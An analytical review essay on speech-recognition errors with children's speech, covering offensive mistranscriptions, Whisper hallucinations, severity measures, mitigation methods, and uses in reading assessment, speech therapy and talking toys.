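The researchers drew 100 random passages whose transcripts contained one of five especially offensive words. Two annotators listened to the audio and found that nobody had said the word in any of them. "Crab" had become "crap", a "beach towel" had become a "bitch towel", and advice to be "strong and brave" like Heracles had become "strong and rape". Amazon's recogniser gave many of the taboo words high confidence scores, so a program that sends only low-confidence words to a human checker would miss them.

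Ramesh and colleagues also tried to repair the errors automatically. They blanked out the taboo word, listed words with a similar spelling or sound, and used a language model to choose the one that best fitted the sentence. The best combination restored the right word in 25% of the Amazon cases and 28% of the YouTube cases. These figures exclude errors that replacing a single word could not fix, so the success rate on all the errors would be lower. Even the best language model chose another taboo word about 15% to 17% of the time.

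### What the videos show about severity

Ramesh and colleagues show that recognisers put offensive words into transcripts of children's videos, but they don't show that errors on children's speech are more severe. Many of the speakers in these videos are adults. The researchers list children's speech among the likely causes of the errors, along with baby talk, background music, songs and non-native speakers, but they don't measure how much each contributes. The recognisers also produced text for some videos that contained no speech, and this text occasionally included offensive words.

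The results by channel don't point clearly to children's voices either. Amazon's transcripts of 1,437 videos from Ryan's World, whose star is a boy, had 383 of the worst words, or 27 per hundred videos. Sesame Street had 5 per hundred. But Blippi, an adult entertainer, had 19, more than the 14 on Like Nastya, whose star is a girl. These rates are only a rough guide because the videos differ in length and amount of music.

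The study also has no comparison group of videos for adults. A recogniser that transcribes "crab" as "crap" in a children's video may make the same mistake in a cookery programme for adults. Without the total number of errors, the share that were harmful cannot be calculated even for the children's videos. Amazon's transcripts had about 813 of the worst words in 7,013 videos. If the average video has 1,000 words and the recogniser got 15% of them wrong, both of which are guesses, roughly one error in 1,300 would have been one of these words.

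Most of the examples that Ramesh and colleagues call "inappropriate content hallucination" have a clear basis in the audio. Writing "crap" for "crab" confuses two similar sounds, which is a different failure from writing a sentence over silence. YouTube's transcripts contained about 57 of the worst words, a fourteenth as many as those from Amazon's recogniser. YouTube may have used a better recogniser or filtered its captions.

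The study's strongest implication is that the same wrong word does more harm when the reader is a six-year-old who is learning to read from the captions. The number of children who saw these captions is unknown. Ramesh and colleagues found that most English subtitles were switched off in the YouTube Kids app, although the same videos had them on ordinary YouTube.

These recognisers are at least four years old, so the study doesn't show how often a recogniser released in 2026 would make the same mistakes. Ramesh and colleagues released 652 of the difficult clips with correct transcripts, which would make it easy to repeat the test on current recognisers, but later studies of hallucination have mostly used other recordings.

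### Invented sentences and long pauses

The closest parallel for children comes from research on adults with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper as it was in spring 2023 on 13,140 short recordings from 437 people, some with aphasia and some without. They ran each recording through Whisper twice, because invented text tended to change between runs while correct text stayed the same. They then checked the suspicious cases by hand.

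In its transcripts of 187 recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody said. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the invented passages to be harmful. Some contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, while others gave people made-up names, relatives or illnesses. A smaller group sounded like something a broadcaster would say or directed the reader to a website. For example, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" to the end of one speaker's account of Cinderella dancing with the prince.

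Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. When the groups were matched by age, gender, education and other traits, the rates were 1.8% and 1.1%. Pauses seem to explain part of the difference. On average, 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the other speakers. Whisper was more likely to invent text in recordings with more silence.

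This is a difference in frequency. Koenecke and colleagues report the 38% harmful share only for all speakers together, so it isn't known whether the inventions were also more harmful for people with aphasia. Separate figures would not have settled this, because with only about 90 affected recordings in each group, the harmful shares could differ by up to about 14 percentage points by chance alone.

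Whisper has since improved. When Koenecke and colleagues reran it on the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations. Recognisers from Google and four other companies produced none on the same recordings, but the comparison favours them because the researchers had chosen recordings on which Whisper had failed.

Recognisers could make more errors when children stop to think in a noisy room. Tay and colleagues inserted short stretches of noise between pieces of speech and retested their seven recognisers. The average word error rate rose from 19.9% to 87.6% in English conversation, but only from 4.1% to 6.7% in read sentences. Neither set of recordings was a test of children's speech.

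### Hallucination and distribution shift

If hallucinations increase faster than other errors as speech differs more from the training data, then errors on an underrepresented group should become more severe as well as more frequent. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) examines this across many recognisers and test sets. It measures the share of recordings whose transcript contains a hallucination, as judged by the language model GPT-4o mini.

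To measure the shift, Atwany and colleagues compared how a recogniser represents two sets of recordings internally. They fed it LibriSpeech audiobooks and then a new test set, and averaged the vectors in each layer of the network. In the form they give, the measure is:

shift = average over all layers of |mean vector for LibriSpeech − mean vector for the new set|²

If the recogniser represents both sets similarly, the averages lie close together and the shift is small. Atwany and colleagues call this central moment discrepancy, although the full measure also compares how the vectors spread around their averages. Across test sets, the shift had a correlation of 0.91 with the increase in hallucinations, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. The correlation with the increase in WER was slightly weaker.

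These are some of the results for Whisper large-v3:

| Recordings | WER | Recordings with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical conversations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| US Supreme Court | 18.8% | 15.4% |
| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| Speech recorded at home | 32.4% | 15.8% |

WER is about 15 times as high on home recordings as on audiobooks, and the hallucination rate is about 50 times as high. The second ratio is rough because the audiobook rate, 0.3%, is only three of 1,000 clips. Still, one would expect this pattern if errors became more severe under distribution shift.

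In the table, Whisper has nearly the same WER on the medical and court recordings but hallucinates more than three times as often on the court ones. WER alone is therefore a poor guide to how often Whisper will hallucinate on a group's speech. None of the test sets consists of children's speech, so the correlation between WER and hallucinations is a reason to expect more hallucinations on children, but not a measurement of them. The test sets also differ in noise, clip length and subject, any of which could increase hallucinations even if the voices were not unusual.

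The recogniser's design also matters. On the home recordings, HuBERT, which has no text decoder, made far more errors than Whisper, with a WER of 58.5%, but hallucinated slightly less often, in 14.3% of clips. For a user who can work out a badly spelt word, its transcripts might do less harm than their WER implies.

Tay and colleagues used the same kind of measure on seven newer recognisers. The recognisers hallucinated in 20.5% to 38.5% of clips of very short English utterances, and in 6.1% to 12.4% of longer clips that broke off mid-sentence. Young children often speak in very short utterances, so recognisers may hallucinate more often on their speech for that reason alone.

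The most accurate recogniser sometimes hallucinated more than a less accurate one. On the short clips, Deepgram's Nova 2 had a much lower WER than Google's Gemini 3 Pro but hallucinated more often, in 36.3% of clips compared with 27.3%. Tay and colleagues don't give hallucination rates for their recordings of children. The only error they print from a child's speech is a substitution of similar-sounding words, in which "he was searching for him everywhere" became "they were shouting for him everywhere". The transcript is fluent and plausible, so a reader without the recording would have no reason to doubt it.

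### Judging how bad an error is

Errors other than hallucinations can also be severe. A single wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence or barely change it, and several measures are meant to capture this difference by comparing the meaning of the transcript with the meaning of what was said.

SemDist and BERTScore turn each text into vectors using a language model. SemDist does this for whole sentences and BERTScore for words. If u and v are the vectors for the reference and the output, their similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

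similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

A similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. These measures rightly treat "going to" and "gonna" as close, but they can miss the errors most likely to cause harm. Words with opposite meanings often get similar vectors because people use them in similar sentences, so the score may barely change when "not" is added. A teacher or doctor also learns little about what went wrong from a score of 0.92.

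In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, three linguists examined five minutes of conversation from each of 13 young British men, transcribed by a version of Whisper designed to hallucinate less. They sorted every substitution by whether it kept the original meaning, made sense in the sentence and sounded like the spoken words. They judged that 88.5% of the substitutions lost the original meaning.

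If a harmful error is one that changes the meaning, that figure leaves little room for the share of harmful errors to be higher for children. Even if every substitution on children's speech changed the meaning, the share would be only about 1.13 times the adult share. Any extra harm to children would then have to come almost entirely from the number of errors or how serious their consequences are.

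In 26.5% of the substitutions, the wrong words made sense and resembled the sounds in the recording but had a different meaning, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". A person checking the transcript is most likely to miss these errors. Even the three linguists overlooked several errors in their early rounds of correction. The share could be higher for children if a decoder with little clear sound to work from writes more fluent but wrong sentences, or lower if children's unusual phrasing turns more of the errors into obvious nonsense.

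Insertions made up about 4% of these men's errors, but that figure isn't comparable with the 56% for Whisper on kindergartners' speech. The linguists counted "some of us" for "summer's" as a single substitution, while under WER it would be one substitution and two insertions. The men also spoke at length into good microphones, and their accents were the main difficulty.

### How reliable are the judges?

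The linguists describe their judgements as fairly subjective, and other studies show how much judges can disagree. Atwany and colleagues had two people classify each of 500 bad transcripts, and the two agreed on 71% of them. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human judge 60% of the time and with another language model, Gemini 2.0, 78% of the time.

Those percentages include agreement by chance. Two judges who flipped coins would still agree on about half of the transcripts. By that standard, the human judges did moderately well and the language model was not far above chance. The higher agreement between the two models may only mean that they share biases. All 500 transcripts had a WER above 60%, though, so they were probably harder to classify than most.

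Judges who see only text may also mistake a child's mispronunciation for a hallucination by the recogniser. If a child says "tea" for "key" and the recogniser writes "tea", a judge who sees only "key" in the reference transcript may suspect that the recogniser made the word up. This is harder to judge than the example Atwany and colleagues' judges saw, in which the output "Thank you" has no obvious connection to "ripped ocean jumper". Young children mispronounce more words than adults, so these misjudgements could make the hallucination rate on their speech look too high. Giving judges a verbatim or phonetic transcript as well would largely prevent this.

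### Reducing hallucinations

Developers now have several ways to make Whisper invent less text when there is no speech. Zolkepli argues that the common remedy, training the model on noise and music with empty transcripts, teaches it to output nothing without teaching it to tell silence from speech. He adds synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching", so that the training data includes cases where the model should transcribe each phrase as well as cases where it should leave it out.

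Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these extra recordings. Adding the recordings reduced invented words on real audio without voices in 31 pairs and improved recognition of spoken phrases in 32.

It is also possible to change Whisper's calculations without retraining it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, collected recordings of noise and compared the decoder's internal vectors when Whisper invented text with those when it correctly wrote nothing. This gave them a few directions in which the two sets of vectors differ most. While Whisper is transcribing, they remove the part of each vector that lies along those directions:

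new h = h − α × (the part of h along the hallucination directions)

Here h is the vector and α sets the strength of the correction. The preferred version applies the correction only if Whisper assigns at least a small probability that the recording contains no speech.

In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) intervene earlier, in the encoder. They use a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to break the encoder's vectors into thousands of features, of which only 50 are active at a time. They then use a simple classifier to find the features that best predict a hallucination, and push about ten of them in the opposite direction.

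| Study | Recordings without speech that produce text, before and after | Cost on real speech |
|---|---|---|
| Zolkepli, silence | 61.9% to 2.4% | audiobook WER rises from 3.5% to 4.1% |
| Zolkepli, real audio without voices | 99.9% to 47.8% | same model as above |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | 31.3% to 3.7% | rejects 0.4% to 10% of speech clips |
| Aparin and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 | 86.9% to 27.3% | audiobook WER rises from 2.1% to 3.7% |

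The starting rates differ partly because the studies count hallucinations differently. For the same large Whisper model on the same collection of city noises, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala counted hallucinations on 76% of clips, while Aparin and colleagues counted them on 96%. The before and after figures are therefore comparable only within each study.

All three remedies reduce invented text substantially, but these researchers measured their effect on accuracy mainly with adult speech, much of it from audiobooks. When Aparin and colleagues used the settings in the table on a Chinese test set, the character error rate rose from 9.3% to 59.9%. They think this is partly because the autoencoder had probably not been trained on Chinese speech. A correction derived from other sounds might also increase errors on children's speech, and the recogniser might misclassify a quiet or unclear child's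 speech as noise.

A remedy for invented text could also cause harm by deleting what the child said. Zolkepli found this trade-off in existing models. The model that invented the least text from noise also produced no text for 58% of clips in which a word or phrase was repeated, and it recovered only 41% of short spoken phrases. Such a recogniser would be a poor choice for a child who stutters or who answers "no no no".

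These methods would also do little to prevent errors such as confusing "crab" with "crap". They target text that appears when there is no speech, but most of the errors in the children's videos were mistranscriptions of actual speech. Fixing those requires better recognition of the sounds or a decoder that takes the audience into account.

### A study that would settle the question

None of these researchers compared the share of errors that were harmful between children and adults. Singh and colleagues split errors by age without examining what the extra words were. Ramesh and colleagues did examine the words, but had no adult group. The design used by Koenecke and colleagues is the best starting point for this comparison because it had two groups and a classification of harm. However, they didn't break down the harmful share by group, and all their speakers were adults.

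A direct comparison could start by having adults and children aged 3 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 11 describe the same pictures and answer the same questions in the same room.

 

Several recognisers, some with a text decoder and some without, would transcribe every recording. Two people would make the reference transcripts, one of what the child said and one of what the child meant to say, so that mispronunciations aren't mistaken for words the recogniser made up.

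The researchers would then draw the same number of errors at random from each age group. Without knowing the speaker's age, judges would compare the intended words with the system's output and decide whether the error changes the meaning, whether a reader would notice it, and whether it adds anything offensive or false about a person. A phonetician would separately listen to the recordings and mark which errors have some basis in the sound. At least two judges should rate every error so that the study can report how much they disagree.

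A study could feasibly collect enough errors to compare the two groups. If 2% of errors are harmful in one group and 4% in the other, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 1,140 errors per group, assuming the errors are independent. That is about 23,000 words of speech from adults with a WER of 5%, and about 5,700 from children with a WER of 20%. Errors from the same child resemble one another, so a real study would need perhaps twice as many errors, spread over dozens of children.

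Errors might become more severe whenever speech is hard to recognise, whoever is speaking. To test this, the researchers could add noise to the adults' recordings until their WER matched the children's, and judge those errors too. If the share of harmful errors was then the same for both groups, a developer could estimate severity from how hard the recordings are to recognise. If the share was still higher for the children, something about their speech, or about the text that recognisers tend to predict from it, would be making the errors worse.

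## What the errors do in classrooms, clinics and toys

Suppose a five-year-old says "tup" for "cup" and the recogniser writes "cup". That works for a talking toy, and a reading program that showed the child the word "cup" can rightly count it as read. But a speech therapist using the transcript won't learn that the child said "t". If the recogniser writes "tup", the therapist can see the mispronunciation, but the reading program marks a correct reading wrong.

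### Reading aloud

Teachers assess reading by following the text while a child reads aloud and marking the mistakes. Software can do this by comparing a recogniser's transcript with the text. It raises a false alarm if the recogniser gets a correctly read word wrong, and it misses a misreading if the recogniser writes the word in the text instead of the wrong word the child said. *ASR In Literacy* (Henkel, Burleigh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a child who says "sit" for "sat" when reading "the cat sat on the mat". The recogniser writes "sat" because it fits the sentence.

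A teacher can check a false alarm by playing back the flagged word, but when the recognizer misses a child's misreading, the transcript matches the page and no word is flagged for the teacher to check.

In *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts*, Gao, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested several systems on 71 Dutch pupils aged 6 to 13 reading a story aloud. Whisper on its own found 31% of the real mistakes (a recall of 0.31), and 54% of the mistakes it flagged were real (a precision of 0.54). If a child misread 8 words out of 100, which is about the average rate the paper cites, Whisper with the same recall and precision would find about 2.5 of the misreadings and miss 5.5. It would flag about 4.6 words in all (2.5 / 0.54), so 2.1 of them would be false alarms.

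| System | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper alone | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Whisper, prompted with invented mistakes | 5.2 | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| The same, with a language model rewriting the transcript | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| The same, with a language model correcting word by word | 5.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The prompt in the second row consisted of unrelated sentences full of invented stumbles, such as "h het it is zon zondag" for "het is zondag" ("it is Sunday"). Whisper tends to imitate the style of a prompt, so it transcribed more of the children's repetitions and false starts. Gao and colleagues also tried inserting mistakes into the story the children were reading, but Whisper sometimes copied those mistakes into its transcript.

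For the last two rows, the language model GPT-4o mini received the story, Whisper's transcript and a second transcript from wav2vec 2.0, which spells words closer to how they sound. When GPT-4o mini wrote a new transcript, it removed most of the mistakes that the prompt had helped Whisper keep. It did much better when it received the transcripts lined up with the story word by word and had to answer in the same form.

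Even the best system would miss 2.4 of the 8 misreadings. But it would flag 7.4 words in total, close to the true number, because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel out. A teacher could therefore put some trust in the child's overall score, but much less in the list of words to practise.

WER is a poor measure of how well a system catches misreadings. The best system's WER was 5.1%, compared with 9.4% for Whisper alone. In the example, a program that printed the story without using the recording would have a WER of 8% if every misreading replaced one word with another. That is better than Whisper alone, but the program would never catch a misreading.

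Even an exact transcript of what a child said isn't enough to score her reading fairly. A child who reads "cup" as "tup" because she can't yet say "k" has read the word correctly. The program has to distinguish her usual pronunciation from a reading mistake, which might require a sample of her speech from outside the test.

In August 2026, Henkel and colleagues judged recognisers ready to transcribe children retelling a story or explaining their thinking, because teachers want the meaning of such speech and the context helps the recogniser. For low-stakes tests of reading fluency, they say that fine-tuning a mid-sized recogniser on 50 to 100 hours of children's speech provides most of the improvement needed. They consider isolated words harder to recognise, and single sounds, as in phonics exercises, harder still. Single sounds need programs built to check whether a child produced a known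 target, such as "th", and trained on recordings with phonetic labels.

This is expert judgement rather than a new experiment. Their pessimism about single sounds fits the results of pasketti-phonetic, which gets 32% of sounds wrong when they are spoken by children aged 5 to 7. They are optimistic about retelling for "young speakers", but this is probably not justified for preschoolers, since even pasketti-word gets 31% of words wrong when they are spoken by children aged 3 and 4.

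### Speech therapy

If a therapist asks a child to say "gate", the child says "gape" and the recogniser writes "gate", a program that compares the transcript with the requested word will miss the mispronunciation. Recognisers learn to make such corrections from transcripts that give the intended word however the speaker pronounced it. A recogniser that is better at recovering intended words can therefore be worse at revealing a speech disorder. Conversely, if a child says "gate" correctly and the recogniser writes "cake", the program may report a disorder that the child doesn't have.

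Patel, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Sound of Syntax*, built a benchmark called SLPHelm to test models on this kind of work. They tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen, on recordings of children with and without speech disorders. Some models processed the audio directly. In other systems, a recogniser made a transcript and a language model judged the text. A speech therapist helped design the labels and reviewed them. These are the best results before any fine-tuning:

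| Task | Best result | System |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether speech is typical or disordered | 56% correct | Qwen2.5-Omni-3B |
| Decide the same by comparing a transcript with the expected words | 75% correct | Qwen-Audio-Chat |
| Transcribe the speech | 33% WER | Whisper |
| Name the type of disorder | 40% correct | Whisper with GPT-4o |
| Name the main symptom | 51% correct | GPT-4o, from audio |

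Children with articulation disorders have physical difficulty making a sound, while those with phonological disorders make errors that follow a pattern, such as always dropping final consonants. Symptoms include substituted, omitted or added sounds, and stuttering. Patel and colleagues compare the models' scores with those of diagnostic systems approved by the US Food and Drug Administration, which typically reach 0.80 to 0.85 on a related measure, the F1 score. Stanford AI Lab concludes in its summary of the work that today's models aren't ready for the clinic.

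GPT-4o identified the right symptom 51% of the time from audio but 33% of the time from a transcript made by a related model, which suggests that transcription discards useful evidence about symptoms. However, it identified the type of disorder more accurately from the transcript (38%) than from audio (30%).

The 75% for comparing transcripts is much less impressive than it looks. Suppose a program calls every recording disordered, and a share p of them really are. It is then correct on a share p of the recordings. Patel and colleagues also report macro F1, which averages a program's scores on the two labels, and for this program it works out as:

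macro F1 = p / (1 + p)

For Qwen-Audio-Chat's exact score, p = 0.747, the formula gives 0.428, which is the macro F1 that Patel and colleagues list. The comparison must therefore have given almost every recording the same label. That label was probably "disordered", because a poor transcript rarely matches the expected words.

### Differences by sex, age and language

Patel and colleagues report that nearly every model diagnosed boys more accurately than girls, and suggest that the training data contained more boys with speech disorders. But when Gemini 2.0 Flash made the transcripts, comparing them with the expected words gave the right diagnosis for 56% of boys' recordings and 26% of girls'. By the same formula, the macro F1 scores, 0.359 and 0.206, again match those of a program that always gives the same answer. A simpler explanation for the gap is therefore that the share of recordings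 from children with disorders differed between boys and girls.

When Gemini diagnosed directly from audio, its scores were similar, at 56% for boys and 30% for girls, so the mix of recordings probably explains most of that gap too. The models also named the type of disorder more accurately for boys. Gemini was right for 44% of boys' recordings and 24% of girls'. But six of the seven systems with results by sex were better at naming girls' symptoms. GPT-4o, for example, named the right symptom for 64% of girls' recordings and 44% of boys'. The difference in transcription was small, with Whisper's WER at 46% for girls and 42% for boys. A fair test would use the same share of disordered speech for both sexes.

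The results by age are even harder to interpret. Patel and colleagues say that models working from audio did worse at naming symptoms in children aged 5 to 7, but their detailed results list identical symptom scores for the youngest and oldest groups, which suggests a copying error. They also say that transcription improved with age, but in the detailed results WER ranges from 265% to 1,090% and the models got almost no words right at any age, so something besides the children's voices was probably at fault.

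The Taiwanese and Cantonese recordings came only from children with typical speech, and the models classified nearly all of them as disordered. Patel and colleagues suspect that the models mistake these languages' tones for symptoms. But no model they list scored above 33% in Spanish, which has no tones, so the models may tend to classify unfamiliar speech in general as disordered. In a clinic, that would send healthy children for assessments they don't need.

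Fine-tuning can make a recogniser better or worse at preserving symptoms, depending on the training transcripts. Patel and colleagues first trained models to write the expected words for all children, which teaches a model to treat "gape" and "gate" alike. They then added an asterisk to every word spoken by a child with a disorder. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy at diagnosis rose from 46% to 67% without the asterisks, and to between 95% and 97% with them.

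That would meet the clinical standard, but there are reasons to doubt the result. The model's scores for diagnosis, type and symptom are identical to three decimal places, which is very unlikely for tasks of such different difficulty. The training and test recordings also came from one collection of 66 children, so the model may have learnt features of how the researchers recorded each group. Another model, Qwen2-Audio, got worse after the same training.

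### Talking toys

Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues (2026), in *Toys that listen, talk, and play*, observed eight children aged 6 to 11 playing with three plush toys at the University of Washington. The toys, Gabbo, Grem and Grok, use large language models to converse. One boy, annoyed with his toy, talked about "killing Grok". The toy misrecognized this as "killing rocks" and replied with unrelated information.

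This is the only clear recognition error that the paper describes. Another child said that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), the university's September account, quotes this just after saying that the toys couldn't respond well to complex questions. In the paper, however, he is complaining that he couldn't make the toy stop talking. He had told it "go to bed", but it only accepted "go to sleep", so a perfect transcript of his words would not have helped.

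Speech recognition didn't cause most of the other frustrations either. The toys told children who wanted music to use a phone app, which two boys called "advertising". The toys also kept talking when children tried to interrupt, and responded to teasing as if it were friendly.

The cause of some failures is unclear. When a girl asked for a story and then told the toy to continue, it either stayed silent or asked what she would like to do today. The recogniser may have failed, or the toy may have recognised her words and lost track of the conversation. Comparing the session videos with the toys' conversation logs could have shown which happened, but Dangol and colleagues don't report doing this.

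The study shows that these breakdowns happen and how some children respond to them. It can't show how common they are or whether younger children have more of them. If a problem affected one child in ten, a group of eight would have a 43% chance of including no affected children (0.9⁸ = 0.43). The children also knew the researchers, had adults beside them, and had only two sessions with toys from one company.

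A child talking to a toy can notice an error straight away and try to fix it. In one study, children repeated themselves, spoke louder, and shook or hit the toys. Some eventually insulted the toys and talked about throwing them away. In *If My Toy Could Talk*, a larger study by Xiao, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), 76 children aged 7 to 9 designed chatbot versions of their own toys and talked to them by typing or speaking. When a toy's behaviour didn't match what they expected, the children mostly corrected it, persisted or tested it again. Neither study measured recognition errors, so the share of children's frustration that comes from misheard words is unknown.

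The confusion between "Grok" and "rocks" did little harm in play. The same kind of error would matter much more if a child told a toy that someone was hurting her and the recogniser transcribed her words as something harmless. A safety filter that checks only the transcript would miss what she said.

### When an imperfect transcript is good enough

Waiting for perfect recognition would mean giving up uses that already work. An error does less harm if the program already has the words the child was supposed to say, if a person checks the result, or if little depends on it. A toy that gets a request for a joke wrong can try again. A researcher who wants to know which words are common in a set of recordings can tolerate many errors in individual sentences.

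In *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments*, for example, Kocharov, Galama and Räsänen (2025) transcribed adults' speech from daylong recordings made with small microphones worn by young children. Whisper's average WER was 51% on all of this speech, but 16% on the 30% of it that a second program had classified as reliable. Word frequencies in the selected transcripts correlated closely with those in human transcripts (0.94 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

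These safeguards are weaker in a reading test. If a child misreads "sat" as "sit" and the recogniser transcribes it as "sat", the transcript matches the page, so knowing the text doesn't reveal the mistake. A teacher who checks only the flagged words will miss it too. The safeguards therefore work only if a program can identify the reliable transcripts and leave the rest to a person.

### Selecting reliable recordings

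Lathouwers and colleagues tested a simple way to do this on recordings of Dutch children reading. If the recogniser's output exactly matches the text the child was given, the program accepts the recording as correctly read. Otherwise it leaves the recording unclassified. They reasoned that a recogniser is unlikely to produce exactly the right text by accident.

The best recogniser tested was a medium-sized Whisper model fine-tuned on about eight hours of Dutch children's speech. Of 1,550 quiet recordings from the JASMIN corpus, it accepted 651 as correctly read, and 640 of these were correct, a precision of 98.3%. The other 11, out of 830 misread recordings, were misreadings that the recogniser had transcribed as the correct words. The large Whisper model without fine-tuning would have accepted about 106 misreadings. Some of the improvement may come from having the same children in the training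 and test data.

A reading app should treat rejected recordings as undecided, not as misread. On the full DART collection of 2,343 noisy recordings of third-graders, the program accepted 424, only 3 of them wrongly. But it also rejected 859 of the 1,280 correct readings. An app that treated every rejection as a mistake would tell these children they were wrong on two thirds of their correct readings. Passing the rejected recordings to a teacher would avoid this, but the teacher would have to listen to 82% of all the recordings.

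Lathouwers, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Utterance-Level Methods for Identifying Reliable ASR-Output for Child Speech*, extended the method to English and to conversation, where there is no known text. For conversation, they asked GPT-5 whether each transcript contained repeated words or anything odd, and accepted those it judged correct. In the strictest version, an unadapted and a fine-tuned Whisper also had to produce the same text:

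| Recordings | Accepted | Left for a person | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, reading | 26.6% | 73.4% | 98.3% |
| English, reading | 55.9% | 44.1% | 98.4% |
| Dutch, conversation | 40.5% | 59.5% | 97.4% |
| English, conversation | 21.0% | 79.0% | 98.0% |

Agreement between the two recognisers matters a lot in conversational speech. With GPT-5's check alone, precision was 62.1% for unadapted Whisper in Dutch and 88.9% for the fine-tuned version.

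A program can have high precision and still accept many of the misreadings when most of the reading is correct. The English children misread only 6.7% of their prompts, so a program that accepted everything would have a precision of 93.3%. Out of 1,000 English prompts, 67 are misread. The strict method accepts 559 prompts, including about 9 of the misread ones, or about 13% of the misreadings. The Dutch children misread more than half of their prompts, and the method accepts fewer than 1% of those misreadings, although its precision is almost the same. A school should therefore ask what share of misreadings the program accepts, as well as how often the prompts it accepts were read correctly.

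### Do the youngest children lose most?

The Dutch selection tests covered children aged 7 to 11 and the English ones covered grades 2 to 6, so they don't show what happens with younger children. Kocharov and colleagues left out children's own speech because it is so hard to recognise.

The youngest children would probably lose the most, because a program can accept only what the recogniser gets entirely right. Pasketti-word's error rates were 31% at ages 3 and 4 and 11% at ages 5 to 7. If errors on each word were independent, the chance of transcribing a four-word utterance perfectly would be 23% (0.69⁴) for the younger group and 63% (0.89⁴) for the older group. Real errors cluster in difficult recordings, so both figures are probably too low, but the gap would still be large.

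The methods are also poorly suited to young children. Preschoolers can't read aloud, although a program could have them repeat a sentence instead. For conversation, GPT-5 was instructed to reject transcripts with repeated words or "strange words that do not fit". A correct transcript of "he goed home", or of a child who stutters, could fail that check. A researcher who kept only the accepted recordings would then underestimate how often young children speak this way.

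Developers could test a selection method on recordings from children aged 3 and over, and report the share it accepts at each age alongside its precision. If it accepted 60% of recordings from seven-year-olds but only 10% from three-year-olds, a preschool teacher would still have to listen to nearly every recording.
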